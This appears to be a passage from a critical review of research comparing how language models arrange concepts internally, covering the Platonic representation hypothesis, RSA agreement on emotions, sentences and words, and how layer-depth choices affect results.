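The Platonic representation hypothesis is the main theoretical reason to expect model families to agree. Huh and colleagues start from a common reality, Z, which consists of the events in the world that generate our data. A photograph and a sentence about the same scene are different projections of Z. Huh and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on images or text converge on one representation of Z, a statistical model of which events occur and how often they occur together. Larger models, more data and more varied tasks should drive this convergence, because a network needs more information about Z to do more tasks well.

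*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, distinguishes two readings of this claim. On the modest reading, models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. On the strong reading, their convergence is evidence that they are recovering the structure of reality. It argues that the evidence doesn't yet support the strong reading, partly because some of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation. RSA can only test the modest reading. If every developer's training text contained the same mistake, the models would all learn it, and their RSA scores would be just as high.

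Even on the modest reading, the hypothesis predicts a trend, so a high score between two models isn't enough to support it. The best support would be scores between independently trained families that rise as the models become more capable, including on fine distinctions. Lasting disagreement between very capable models that noise couldn't explain would count against the hypothesis, as would agreement that depended mainly on a shared developer or shared training data. The evidence on the trend is mixed. Gröger and colleagues found that, after calibration, it remained for shared neighbours but mostly disappeared for global measures.

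### Agreement about emotions

Jeong's study of 21 emotions found high RSA scores between models from different developers. Jeong treats five model lines as mature (Qwen 2.5, SmolLM2, Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1) and considers Gemma 3 1B separately. The table shows the RSA scores between instruct models.

| Pairs of instruct models | Number of pairs | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the five lines | 10 | 0.742 to 0.919 | 0.834 |
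| Both models under 4 billion parameters | 3 | 0.813 to 0.842 | 0.825 |
| At least one of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 0.742 to 0.919 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3 1B with each of the five | 5 | 0.527 to 0.625 | 0.575 |

The highest score is between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the lowest is between Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both Llama models come from Meta, so only nine of the ten pairs compare different developers, and those nine average 0.82. The base models had a similar range and mean, and the two Llama base models scored 0.910, so the agreement doesn't depend on post-training.

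These scores show no sign that larger models agree more. Without the Llama pair, the mean for pairs that include a 7B or 8B model is also 0.82, about the same as for the small models. This is a weak test, though, because only one of those six pairs consists of two large models.

The choice of models also affects the result. Jeong leaves Gemma 3 1B out of the main claim because of its high anisotropy. If we include its instruct version, the mean over all fifteen pairs falls to 0.75. Jeong gives 0.7 as the threshold for inclusion in the main group in a figure caption. If Jeong used that threshold to select the models, the selection partly explains why every pair scores above 0.74.

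Jeong overstates the agreement by describing the emotion arrangements as nearly identical. A rank correlation of 0.834 means one model's ranks account for about 70 percent of the variance in the other's. Without a noise ceiling, readers can't tell how much of the remaining 30 percent is noise rather than real disagreement.

Jeong offers three explanations for the agreement but doesn't test them. Training to predict text may lead any model to a similar arrangement of emotions. The models may also have learned the arrangement from the same documents, since their training corpora probably overlap. Or it may come from the way English describes emotion. Comparing models trained on separate corpora, other languages or synthetic text would help distinguish these explanations. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that models should agree even when they share little training text.

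### One pair with opposite behaviour

Jeong also asked whether two models that behave very differently arrange emotions differently. The two models were the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had contrasting results on the Model Temperament Index, a set of behavioural tests that Jeong developed.

One test measures how easily a model gives in to pressure. The model answers a factual question correctly, and a simulated user then insists on a wrong answer for five turns. Qwen gave in in eight of ten scenarios and Llama in two of ten. These rates are imprecise because the samples are small, but if the two models were equally likely to give in, a difference this large would occur only about 2 percent of the time.

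A second test measures how well a model follows rules about form, such as answering in exactly three sentences or avoiding the word "the". Qwen scored 0.61 and Llama 0.85. Jeong counted only the tasks each model had shown it could do, which left six for Qwen and eight for Llama. Some of the gap in scores may therefore come from the difference in tasks.

Despite these differences, the two models' emotion matrices have an RSA score of 0.813. This is slightly below the mean of 0.834 for the mature models, although Jeong describes it as slightly above. It is also narrowly the lowest of the three scores between small models.

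This pair shows that two models can differ greatly in how easily they yield and still arrange emotions in much the same way. One pair can't show that the two properties are unrelated in general. Researchers would need to test many pairs to see whether those that differ more in behaviour tend to have lower RSA scores.

The score measures only how 21 emotions relate to one another when a model processes short third-person passages, so it doesn't establish Jeong's conclusion that the difference in behaviour must arise downstream of the emotion representation. Two models with identical matrices could still differ in how strongly their hidden states represent anxiety when a user pushes back. They could also yield or hold firm for reasons unrelated to emotion.

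### Agreement about sentences

Agreement is lower when the inputs are ordinary sentences. Wu and Khosla compared 16 models on 10,000 sentences from each of two web corpora. Eight are encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which process the context on both sides of each word. The other eight, which process text from left to right, are two sizes of GPT-2, two Llama 3.2 models, two Qwen 2.5 models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

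The mean RSA score over all pairs of sentences was about 0.53. When Wu and Khosla compared only each sentence's 50 nearest neighbours (0.5 percent of the set), the score fell to about 0.10, and with 2,000 neighbours (20 percent) it was 0.31. The narrower range of distances probably explains part of the drop, so the models may disagree less about close sentences than these scores suggest. Still, the results are consistent with models sharing a rough layout of topics and differing on finer distinctions.

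To see what the models agree about, Wu and Khosla built groups of 50 sentences that share one property. They used one language model to write the sentences and another to check them. The table shows the average score within each kind of group. For comparison, the score across sentences from different groups was 0.48.

| What the sentences in a group share | Mean RSA score |
|---|---|
| The task or the correct response | 0.52 |
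| The meaning, in different words and grammar | 0.50 |
| The surrounding discourse | 0.46 |
| The relation described, with different entities | 0.44 |
| The grammatical form, with different words and meanings | 0.33 |

The agreement score is lowest for sentences with the same grammatical form, which differ mainly in content. It is much higher for sentences with the same meaning, which differ mainly in wording and form. Much of the agreement about single sentences may therefore reflect how they are written rather than what they are about.

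### Testing agreement with altered sentences

Wu and Khosla's counterfactual RSA, in which only model B receives altered sentences, tests this more directly.

They applied four kinds of alteration, each to 750 sentences. The first changes logical scope, for example from "Nobody is riding the bicycle" to "A person is riding the bicycle". The second changes event roles, so "The president advised the doctor" becomes "The doctor advised the president". The third changes which noun belongs to which clause, and the fourth reverses the order of two sentences in a short story. Changing logical scope lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.18, while the other three alterations barely affected it. Wu and Khosla found the same contrast using Procrustes alignment and an unrestricted linear map.

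Models may represent who advised whom even though swapping the roles has little effect on the RSA score. The swapped sentence contains the same words, so its average over tokens could differ from the original's in a way that clearly identifies the adviser but is too small, compared with the distance to an unrelated sentence, to change the score much.

The large effect of logical scope is also open to interpretation, because this alteration replaces words as well as changing the meaning. It may reverse a broad division in the data too. Suppose the original sentences include both negated and affirmative ones, and both models keep the two kinds apart. Altering every sentence moves each one to the opposite side in model B. An original affirmative sentence is then far from altered versions of other affirmative sentences and close to altered versions of negated ones, the opposite of model A's pattern.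 Wu and Khosla acknowledge that an alteration can change several properties at once, so a drop in the score shows sensitivity to the alteration as a whole but doesn't show which property caused it.

Further experiments changed the wording, the word order or the words themselves. Pseudowords are invented words that look like English. In some experiments, only one model received altered text, while in others both received the same altered text. Each experiment has its own baseline, so scores are comparable only within an experiment.

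| Change | Models given altered text | Score for natural sentences | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with the same meaning | One | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| All words in random order | One | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | One | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Content words only, in random order | Both | 0.48 or higher | 0.38 |
| Pseudowords in place of content words | Both | 0.48 or higher | 0.34 |
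| Pseudowords only, in random order | Both | 0.48 or higher | 0.31 |

Scrambling a sentence more than halves the agreement score between models even though it keeps every word, while paraphrasing replaces many of the words and hardly changes the score. Shared vocabulary therefore can't explain all of the agreement. But scrambled text is unusual input, so some of the drop could come from models processing it in idiosyncratic ways, which they may do, rather than from the loss of meaning.

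The last row shows that models still agree somewhat about text with neither meaning nor grammar, so two language models can have an RSA score of 0.31 without any shared understanding of the text. The agreement may come from list length or similar spellings, because the pseudowords match the length and letter patterns of the words they replace.

### Agreement about words

A third kind of test uses individual words. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) compared eight instruct models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 5,000 common English nouns. They tested how well each model's hidden states match those of other models and its own choices of related words.

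They measured this behaviour with two tasks from psychology. In the forced-choice task, a model receives one noun and 16 candidates and picks the two most closely related. Each noun had 313 trials, enough to pair it once with every other noun on the list. In the free-association task, a model receives one noun and names five associated words. The researchers repeated this 126 times per noun. For both tasks, two nouns count as similar if they lead to similar answers.

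The table shows the Pearson correlation between the hidden states and each reference, averaged over models, layers and four ways of extracting the vectors. The consensus is the average similarity matrix of the other seven models. FastText is an older method that gives each word one vector, regardless of context.

| Reference | Mean correlation with a model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Consensus of the other seven models | 0.74 |
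| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A consensus score is higher than a typical score between two models, because averaging removes some of what is peculiar to each one. If every pair of models has the same correlation $r$ and the matrices have equal variance, a model's correlation with the average of $k$ others is:

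$$r_{\text{consensus}} = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}}$$

With seven other models, a consensus score of 0.74 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.60, which is much closer to Wu and Khosla's 0.53. This estimate is rough because the consensus also averages over all the layers of each model.

A word's nearest neighbours are also similar across models. On average, a model shares 51 percent of a word's five nearest neighbours with the consensus, and 56 percent of the word's 200 nearest. The overlap expected by chance is 0.1 percent for the five nearest and 4 percent for the 200 nearest.

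In this study, other models' hidden states predicted a model's hidden states better than its own word choices did. In a regression tested on unseen words, FastText, BERT and the consensus together explained 56.9 percent of the variance in hidden-state similarity. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this only to 58.7 percent.

The gap between the two tasks suggests that the link with behaviour looks weak partly because of how behaviour is measured. Forced choice limits the answers to a shared list, so different nouns often lead to the same answers. Free associations can be any words, so two related nouns may have few answers in common. Jeong's contrast between Qwen and Llama is less surprising given that even judgments of word similarity only partly reflect how the hidden states are arranged. Yielding to a user reflects a model's arrangement of emotions much less directly.

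### Why the levels differ

Jeong's mean of 0.83 and Wu and Khosla's 0.53 don't contradict each other, because the two studies differ in their inputs, layers and models.

Jeong's 21 emotions include strong contrasts, such as blissful and desperate, that any competent model should separate. Web sentences, by contrast, vary in topic, length, style and grammar at once, and models can weigh these differences in many ways. Averaging over texts can also raise agreement because it removes details specific to one text. Hollowell's matrices, each built from 1,200 stories per emotion, agree almost perfectly across the three sizes of Gemma 2. But Jeong may have used as few as one passage per emotion, so averaging may explain little of Jeong's result.

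Other studies confirm that the choice of inputs matters. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* compares vectors for six emotions from seven sources of stories and images. The median RSA score was 0.95 between models given the same source, but only 0.66 between sources within one model. Jeong gave every model the same passages, so the high scores may depend partly on them. Giving each model its own passages would be a stricter test.

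Schiekiera and colleagues found a similar effect with the same models and words. Agreement with the consensus was 0.79 to 0.80 when each noun appeared in a fixed prompt, such as a question about its meaning, but only 0.57 when they averaged each noun's hidden states over 50 web sentences. Averaging over more text doesn't always raise agreement. They suggest that natural sentences mix a word's different senses and topics, which dilutes the information about the word itself.

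The studies also used different layers. For each model, Jeong used the layer where the emotion vectors were furthest apart, which was never near the end of the network. Wu and Khosla took every model's hidden states from the second-to-last layer, where they may largely reflect the model's upcoming output. In their analysis across layers, RSA scores generally declined with depth, so an earlier layer would probably have given a higher score.

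Finally, the studies compared different models. Jeong compared recent models that all predict the next token. Of Wu and Khosla's 120 pairs, 64 consist of an encoder and a left-to-right model, and only 15 consist of two of the six recent models. Schiekiera and colleagues found that BERT correlated at only 0.11 with their eight models. That comparison may understate the agreement because it uses BERT's final layer and a single prompt, but a pool with many encoders will probably have lower average agreement.

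No study has separated these causes. A researcher could do so by running Jeong's passages through Wu and Khosla's models, first at each model's best layer for emotions and then at its second-to-last layer.

### What predicts agreement

If scale makes models converge, as the Platonic hypothesis predicts, size should help to explain which models are alike. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 43 models from ten families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. Most are transformers, the standard design for language models, which use attention to move information between tokens. The others are recurrent networks or state-space models, which read a text in order and update a running summary of it.

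They compared the models by which features of a sentence determine its hidden state. Their 7,700 artificial sentences contain relative clauses and vary in twelve features, such as clause type, tense and word frequency. For sentences $i$ and $j$, let $\delta_{ij}$ list their differences on the features, for example 0 for the same tense and 1 for different tenses. At each layer, they predict the distance between the two hidden states as:

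$$\hat{D}_{ij} = \sqrt{\delta_{ij}^\top W\,\delta_{ij}}$$

The matrix $W$ contains a weight for each feature and each pair of features. Training adjusts these weights to maximise the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual distances. In effect, this compares a model with several hypothesis matrices at once and finds the best mix of them.

Jalouzot and colleagues measure a feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much the correlation falls. A layer's linguistic signature is the list of feature importances at that layer. Two models are alike if their signatures change in similar ways from the first layer to the last, even if one model has more layers.

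They then used the same method to test which model properties predict differences between signatures. Release date was the strongest predictor, followed by family. Parameter count, the amount of training text and the number of layers mattered less, and architecture mattered little. In one example, a layer of Pythia 6.9B, a transformer, was much closer to a layer of Mamba 790M, a state-space model, than to one of Qwen3 4B, another transformer. The type of relative clause strongly affected the hidden states of the Pythia and Mamba layers but had little effect on those of the Qwen3 layer.

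Jeong's highest score was between the two Llama models, which is consistent with the family result. Jalouzot and colleagues place Llama 3.1 8B in the Llama 3.2 family because they consider the differences minimal, and they describe that family as distilled. If Llama 3.2 3B learned from a larger Llama 3.1 model, that training would partly explain why the two Llama models' emotion matrices are similar.

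The role of release date is harder to interpret because Jalouzot and colleagues use it as a proxy for many things that changed together, including architecture details, training methods and data. Models in the same family also tend to have similar dates, so the effect of date has to be estimated mainly by comparing ten families, which is a small sample. The sentences cover only a few grammatical constructions, so the results might differ for emotions or ordinary text.

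Jalouzot and colleagues interpret their findings as partial convergence, in which different architectures can develop similar signatures but families and generations remain distinct. The release dates may not support even that conclusion, because if models from the same period are alike, two models from 2019 could resemble each other as much as two recent ones do. To demonstrate convergence, researchers would have to show that recent models from different families are more alike than older ones were.

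## Locating concept structure by normalised depth

The studies in the previous section took hidden states from different parts of their models. Layer numbers can't show which layers correspond across models, because layer 24 is near the end of a 26-layer model but only about halfway through a 46-layer one. Researchers therefore use normalised depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the model's number of layers.

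Matching layers in this way assumes that models arrange their inputs similarly at the same fraction of their depth. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, tested this on a wide range of language models. They found that layers at different depths within one model arranged the same inputs differently, while layers at corresponding depths in different models tended to arrange them alike. A table with one model's layers as rows and another's as columns should therefore have its highest similarities along the diagonal, and they developed a statistical test for this pattern.

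They also found that similarity between models was as high in early layers as in middle and late layers. Wu and Khosla found instead that similarity generally declined with depth, but half of their models were encoders, which may explain the difference. Even if depths generally correspond across models, a particular structure, such as the arrangement of emotions, may not form at the same fraction of depth in every model.

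### Counting layers

Researchers calculate normalised depth in slightly different ways. Some count the embeddings as layer 0, so layer 1 is the output of the first block. Others, including Hollowell and Jeong, count the first block's output as layer 0. Some divide the layer number by the layer count, and others divide it by the highest layer number. The table applies these conventions to two hidden states.

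| Convention | Output of the 8th of 26 blocks | Output of the 24th of 46 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings are layer 0 | 8/26 = 30.8% | 24/46 = 52.2% |
| First block's output is layer 0, divided by the layer count | 7/26 = 26.9% | 23/46 = 50.0% |
| First block's output is layer 0, divided by the highest number | 7/25 = 28.0% | 23/45 = 51.1% |

If the embeddings are numbered layer 0, the highest layer number equals the layer count, so dividing by either gives the same normalised depth. If the first block's output is layer 0, dividing by the layer count gives the last layer a depth below 100 percent.

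These differences matter little for a broad trend, but they can change which layer a rule selects. Hollowell takes emotion vectors two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 2 model. For the 26-layer model, this gives 17.33, which rounds to layer 17, the output of the 18th block in Hollowell's numbering. A researcher applying the same rule but counting the embeddings as layer 0 would use the output of the 17th block.

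Rounding to a whole layer also makes relative depth differ between models. The rule gives layer 17 of 26 (65.4 percent) for the 2B model, layer 28 of 42 (66.7 percent) for the 9B model and layer 31 of 46 (67.4 percent) for the 27B model. Deeper models allow a closer match to any target depth, since one layer is 3.8 percent of a 26-layer model and 1.25 percent of an 80-layer one.

### Averaging curves from different models

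To summarise how a score changes with depth across many models, researchers often average the models' curves. The curves have different numbers of points, so the researcher first estimates each one at a common set of depths. If a model has score $m_l$ at depth $d_l$ and $m_{l+1}$ at depth $d_{l+1}$, linear interpolation estimates the score at a depth $d$ between them as:

$$m(d) = m_l + \frac{d-d_l}{d_{l+1}-d_l}\,(m_{l+1}-m_l)$$

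Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, studied eleven Llama and Qwen base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted the embeddings as layer 0 and divided each layer's number by the highest to get its depth. They excluded the embeddings and the final layer, which leaves 27 layers in Llama 3.2 3B and 79 in Llama 3.1 70B. They then interpolated each curve onto 50 equally spaced depths. For the 3B model, that is nearly twice as many points as measured layers, so its curve looks more detailed than the data behind it.

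Averaging can also produce a shape that no single model has. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 1 at 25 percent of depth in one model, 50 percent in another and 75 percent in a third. The average rises in three steps, and with more models it would look like a gradual climb. If one model has a single peak at 30 percent and another at 60 percent, their average has two lower peaks. Zeng and Wang show the standard error around the average, which measures uncertainty about the mean. With eleven models, the standard error is less than a third of the standard deviation between them, so a narrow band doesn't imply that their curves have the same shape. Plotting each model's curve alongside the average would show whether they do.

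Zeng and Wang's task tests whether a model can infer a hidden rule. The model is given a pseudoword such as "baf", answers "left" or "right", and is told whether it was correct. Occasionally, the correct answers for all four pseudowords reverse without notice. A model that infers the reversal from one mistake can answer correctly for the other three pseudowords the first time each appears under the new rule.

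To find out where the models represent the current rule, Zeng and Wang trained a linear classifier to identify the rule from hidden states for two of the pseudowords, then tested the classifier on the other two. They divided each model's layers into three blocks, which reduces noise but gives only a rough location. In the deepest block, the classifier's accuracy was 0.92 in sessions where the model made the inference and 0.81 in sessions where it didn't. Hidden states in the earliest block were already enough to identify the pseudoword itself.

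They then trained the models to represent the rule, the response and the reward along consistent directions. Applying this training objective to the earliest block raised accuracy on the first test after a reversal by only 5 percentage points, compared with 17 for the middle block and 21 for the deepest. This supports the view that the deeper layers matter more for the inference, but the comparison may favour them. An objective applied to one layer can change the parameters of that layer and those before it, but not those after it. Unless Zeng and Wang restricted which parameters could change, training at the deeper blocks could therefore change more of the network.

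### Four meanings of "emergence"

Researchers who say that a structure emerges at a certain depth may be measuring any of four things.

| Meaning | Measurement at each layer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people or a hypothesis | Correlation with human ratings or a hypothesis matrix | Structure that the ratings or hypothesis don't describe |
| Agreement with a later layer | Similarity between this layer's matrix and the later layer's | Structure that the model develops early and then discards |
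| Separation | How far apart the concept vectors are | Whether related concepts are near each other |
| Readability in the output vocabulary | How strongly a concept's vector promotes its own word | Information in a format that the output step can't use |

Researchers could use several criteria for the depth at which emotion structure appears, and these can give very different answers even for a single model. In the base Gemma 2 27B, vectors built from the embedding table already show a moderate correlation with human ratings of pleasantness. The similarity matrix settles into its later form halfway through the model. By a strict standard, emotion words become readable only at layer 34 of 46, or 74 percent of depth.

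Published studies also place the representation of emotion at different depths. In the earlier paper on this model, Hollowell cites work by Tak and colleagues and by Zhang and Zhong that found emotion most clearly in the middle layers. Hollowell also cites Maheswaran and Desarkar, who identified a representation in later layers that was consistent across datasets. These findings may be compatible, because the layer where emotions are easiest to tell apart need not be the one where their representation varies least between datasets.

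Agreement with a later reference layer must reach its maximum at that layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers will usually be similar too. A rise towards the reference layer is therefore expected in any model, and the useful information is how early agreement becomes high and whether it rises gradually or abruptly.

### Choosing the layer with the lowest mean cosine

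For each model, Jeong computed the average cosine between all pairs of the 21 centred emotion vectors at every layer. Jeong then chose the layer with the lowest average for analysis, reasoning that the emotions are furthest apart there.

This rule has a mathematical weakness. Let $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ be the centred vectors and $u_i = v_i/\lVert v_i\rVert$ the same vectors scaled to length 1. The cosine between two concepts is $u_i \cdot u_j$. Expanding the squared length of the sum of all the $u_i$ gives $n$ terms equal to 1, plus every pairwise cosine counted twice. The mean cosine is therefore:

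$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} u_i\cdot u_j = \frac{\left\lVert\sum_i u_i\right\rVert^2 - n}{n(n-1)} \;\geq\; -\frac{1}{n-1}$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the mean cosine can't fall below $-1/(n-1)$. It reaches this minimum when the $u_i$ sum to zero. Centring already makes the $v_i$ sum to zero, so if they all have the same length $r$, then:

$$\sum_i u_i = \frac{1}{r}\sum_i v_i = 0$$

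If the vectors have equal lengths, the score is therefore the lowest possible, whatever their directions. The table shows three possible layers for the same four emotions, and the vectors in each layer sum to zero.

| Emotion | Layer P | Layer Q | Layer R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Delight | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| Grief | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Misery | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −2) |
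| Mean cosine | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.27 |

Layers P and Q both reach the minimum mean cosine for four vectors. Layer P gives each emotion its own direction, while layer Q doesn't distinguish joy from delight or grief from misery. Layer R distinguishes all four but has a higher mean cosine because its vectors differ in length. Jeong's rule would therefore choose layer Q over layer R.

With 21 emotions, the minimum is −0.05. If the vectors have similar lengths throughout a model, many layers will score close to this value and tiny differences will decide which one the rule selects. Even a layer whose emotion vectors were pure noise would score close to the minimum after centring, because random vectors with thousands of coordinates tend to have nearly equal lengths. A more direct test of separation would hold out some passages and check, at each layer, how often a passage's hidden state is closest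 to the vector for the correct emotion.

The rule selected these layers in Jeong's twelve models:

| Model | Layers | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 9 (34.6%) | 15 (57.7%) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28 | 15 (53.6%) | 15 (53.6%) |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 24 | 13 (54.2%) | 11 (45.8%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 11 (39.3%) | 11 (39.3%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32 | 13 (40.6%) | 13 (40.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 12 (37.5%) | 12 (37.5%) |

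Jeong's text gives the range of depths as 25 to 58 percent, but no model in the list of results is below 34.6 percent. Depth correlates only weakly with model size (correlation −0.48, p = 0.11). The p value is probably too low, because the test treats the base and instruct versions of a model as independent.

Jeong interprets the best depth as a family signature because it is similar within each family and differs between some families. The evidence is thin. Only the Llama models allow a comparison between sizes within a family, and Mistral 7B's best depth is within about 3 points of both Llama sizes, or roughly one layer. Most of the apparent clustering comes from base and instruct versions that share a pretraining run. Testing the idea would require several sizes from each of several families.

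Gemma 3 1B seems to be an exception, with a shift of 23 points between its base and instruct versions, but this could be an artefact of numerical precision. Because the base version had invalid fp16 values, Jeong could search only its first half, which excluded layer 15, the best layer in the instruct version.

The rule's weakness doesn't invalidate Jeong's high RSA scores between families, because the rule doesn't depend on the other models. The rule may even have lowered the scores by pairing layers that don't correspond. Repeating the comparison at equal normalised depths would show how much the scores depend on the rule.

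### When the arrangement settles in Gemma 2

Hollowell tested how early the similarities between a model's emotion vectors settle into the pattern they have at the analysis layer. For every layer, Hollowell built a matrix of the cosines between all 171 emotion vectors. Hollowell then compared each matrix with the one at the analysis layer by taking the cosine between their entries. The consolidation layer is the first layer where the cosine between the two matrices reaches 0.97 and stays there for three layers.

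| Model | Consolidation, base | Consolidation, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 7 of 26 (27%) | Layer 7 of 26 (27%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | Layer 9 of 42 (21%) | Layer 10 of 42 (24%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | Layer 23 of 46 (50%) | Layer 23 of 46 (50%) |

The arrangement settles much later in the 27B model than in the smaller ones, both in number of layers and as a fraction of depth. In the 2B model it settles at 27 percent of depth. The same fraction would be layer 12 in the 27B model, but the observed layer is almost twice as deep.

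The result doesn't depend heavily on the threshold of 0.97. With thresholds from 0.95 to 0.98, consolidation in the 27B models moved by at most one layer, and in the smaller models it stayed between about a seventh and a third of the way through the network. Hollowell redrew the neutral dialogues used to clean the vectors, and in all 500 redraws consolidation in the 27B models was at layer 23 or 24.

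In Hollowell's earlier sweep of the base 27B model, agreement with the layer 31 matrix rose from 0.89 to nearly 0.999 between layers 22 and 26, then stayed at about 0.999 from layer 27 to layer 34. The matrix already resembled its later form before layer 22, so consolidation here means refining an existing arrangement. Because agreement is so stable after layer 26, a study of the full matrix could use layer 30 instead of 31 with little change.

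Distillation, rather than size, could explain why the 2B and 9B models settle earlier, because Google DeepMind used it only for those two. The 9B model is also evidence against a simple effect of the number of layers, because it has almost as many as the 27B model and still settles at less than a quarter of its depth.

### When emotion words become readable

A concept vector may be well organised before the model can turn it into words. The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this step to a vector from an earlier layer. With $W_U$ as the output matrix, Hollowell scores the tokens for an emotion vector $v$ as:

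$$s = W_U\left[\frac{v}{\mathrm{rms}(v)}\odot(1+w)\right]$$

The bracket is Gemma 2's final normalisation. It divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, $1+w$. The division scales all the scores equally, so only the learned factors can affect the ranking.

Hollowell then looked up the rank of each emotion's own word among about 256,000 tokens, which could be done for the 140 emotions whose names are single tokens. Hollowell counts emotion words as readable once their median rank is better than 10,000 (roughly the top 4 percent). A vector unrelated to emotion would give a median rank of about 128,000.

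In the 2B and 9B models, the median rank was between 3,700 and 5,100 at layer 0 and never got worse than 7,750. In the 27B models, emotion words began at chance and remained unreadable through the first half of the network.

| Layer | Median rank, 27B base | Median rank, 27B instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127,700 | 128,600 |
| 21 | 25,500 | 26,000 |
| 23 | 6,300 | 3,700 |

Random directions scored near chance in models of all three widths, so the early readability in the smaller models is a property of their emotion vectors. This readability depends partly on the cleaning step. Without cleaning, emotion words in the 2B instruct model are no longer readable at the start of the network.

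In both 27B models, words become readable at layer 23, the same layer where the similarity matrix consolidates. Resampling the neutral dialogues never separated the two events by more than one layer. This suggests that a single change in the model might cause both, but the match depends on how "readable" is defined.

| Required median rank | Layer where the 27B models reach it | Layers after consolidation |
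|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 23 | 0 |
| About 2,300 (base) or 1,700 (instruct) | Between 25 and 26 | 2 to 3 |
| Top 1,000 | 29 | 6 |
| Top 100 | 34 | 11 |

The threshold of 10,000 is arbitrary, so the coincidence is weak evidence for a shared cause. The ranks continue to improve long after the matrix has stabilised. Hollowell had set layers 18 to 28 as the range that would count as a match for the two strictest thresholds, and both fell outside it.

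The embedding tables of the 27B models already contain much of the arrangement, so the late onset also doesn't mean that emotion information is missing from their early layers. The logit lens is known to work less well far from a model's last layer. Hollowell argues that this can't explain the difference between sizes, because the 9B model is almost as deep and its emotion words are readable from the start. But the early layers of the 27B model might use a format that differs more from the final one than the 9B model's early layers do. To check this, a researcher could train a separate translation into the output format for each layer.

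Even the vectors at the analysis layer don't always promote words related to emotion. Hollowell checked the five highest-scoring tokens for twelve emotions in each model, this time without the final normalisation, and used Claude to judge whether at least two were related to emotion. Between seven and eleven of the twelve passed, depending on the model. In the base 9B model, the top five for "guilty" included part of a computer program and words meaning "therefore" in German. So a median rank in the top 10,000 doesn't rule out a vector whose strongest associations look unrelated to the emotion.

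### The effect of moving one layer

Hollowell's second principal component shows how much a result can depend on the choice of layer. In the base 2B model, its correlation with human arousal ratings is 0.499 at layer 17 and 0.656 at layer 18. Hollowell planned in advance to test both layers because two-thirds of the model's depth falls between them.

Using layer 18 instead of layer 17 removes almost all of the apparent gain from scale in the base models, because the 27B correlation at layer 18 is 0.668. The effect is smaller in the instruct models, where the increase from 2B to 27B falls from 0.215 to 0.119. Rounding 17.33 up instead of down would therefore have changed the conclusion about scale in the base models.

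Despite this large jump, the arrangement of the emotion vectors probably didn't change much within one layer, because the 2B matrix had settled about ten layers earlier. The correlation with arousal uses only 45 rated emotions and one component, which carries about 13 percent of the variance. If the second and third components have similar variance, a slight change in the vectors can rotate one towards the other, which would alter the correlation while leaving the full matrix almost unchanged. RSA scores avoid this problem because they don't require picking out individual components.

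Hollowell suggests measuring arousal over a band of layers in future work. For example, a researcher could average the correlation over all layers between 60 and 75 percent of depth. In the 2B model, that band would contain layers 16 to 19, so rounding would no longer determine the result.

### Two peaks in large models

A band of layers or a single best layer describes a structure's location well when the structure builds up once and then fades. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, found a more complicated pattern across the layers of a large model. Bogdan trained probes on the hidden states of very short texts to predict whether an object has some property (an apple is edible), whether two objects are related (a church and an organ), or whether an analogy between four objects is valid (a seed is to a tree as an egg is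 to a chicken).

In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the results fit the common view that later layers represent more abstract information. Properties of single objects were clearest at layers 2 to 7, relations between two objects at layers 8 to 12, and analogies at layers 10 to 15. In the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, however, probe accuracy for both relations and analogies peaked at layers 12 to 16 (about 15 to 20 percent of depth), fell, and peaked again at layers 25 to 33 (about 31 to 41 percent). The same pattern appears in Qwen 2.5 72B, which also has 80 layers, but not in DeepSeek V2.5, a 236-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

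Bogdan interprets the double peak as an effect of scale. But the two Llama models also differ in depth, and the larger one is an instruct model because Meta released no base version of it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to run the same probes on base and instruct versions of several model sizes from one family.

The two peaks are clearest in the outputs that each layer's attention and feed-forward components add to the residual stream. The hidden state accumulates these outputs, so its similarity matrix might change much less between the peaks. Probe accuracy measures only whether a linear classifier can recover a label, and no one has tested whether an RSA score with a hypothesis matrix would rise and fall in the same way.

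If it did, comparing a small and a large Llama model at equal normalised depth could be misleading. At 25 percent of depth, the large model would be between its two peaks, while the small model would be approaching its only peak. Averaging their curves could hide the dip between the large model's peaks.

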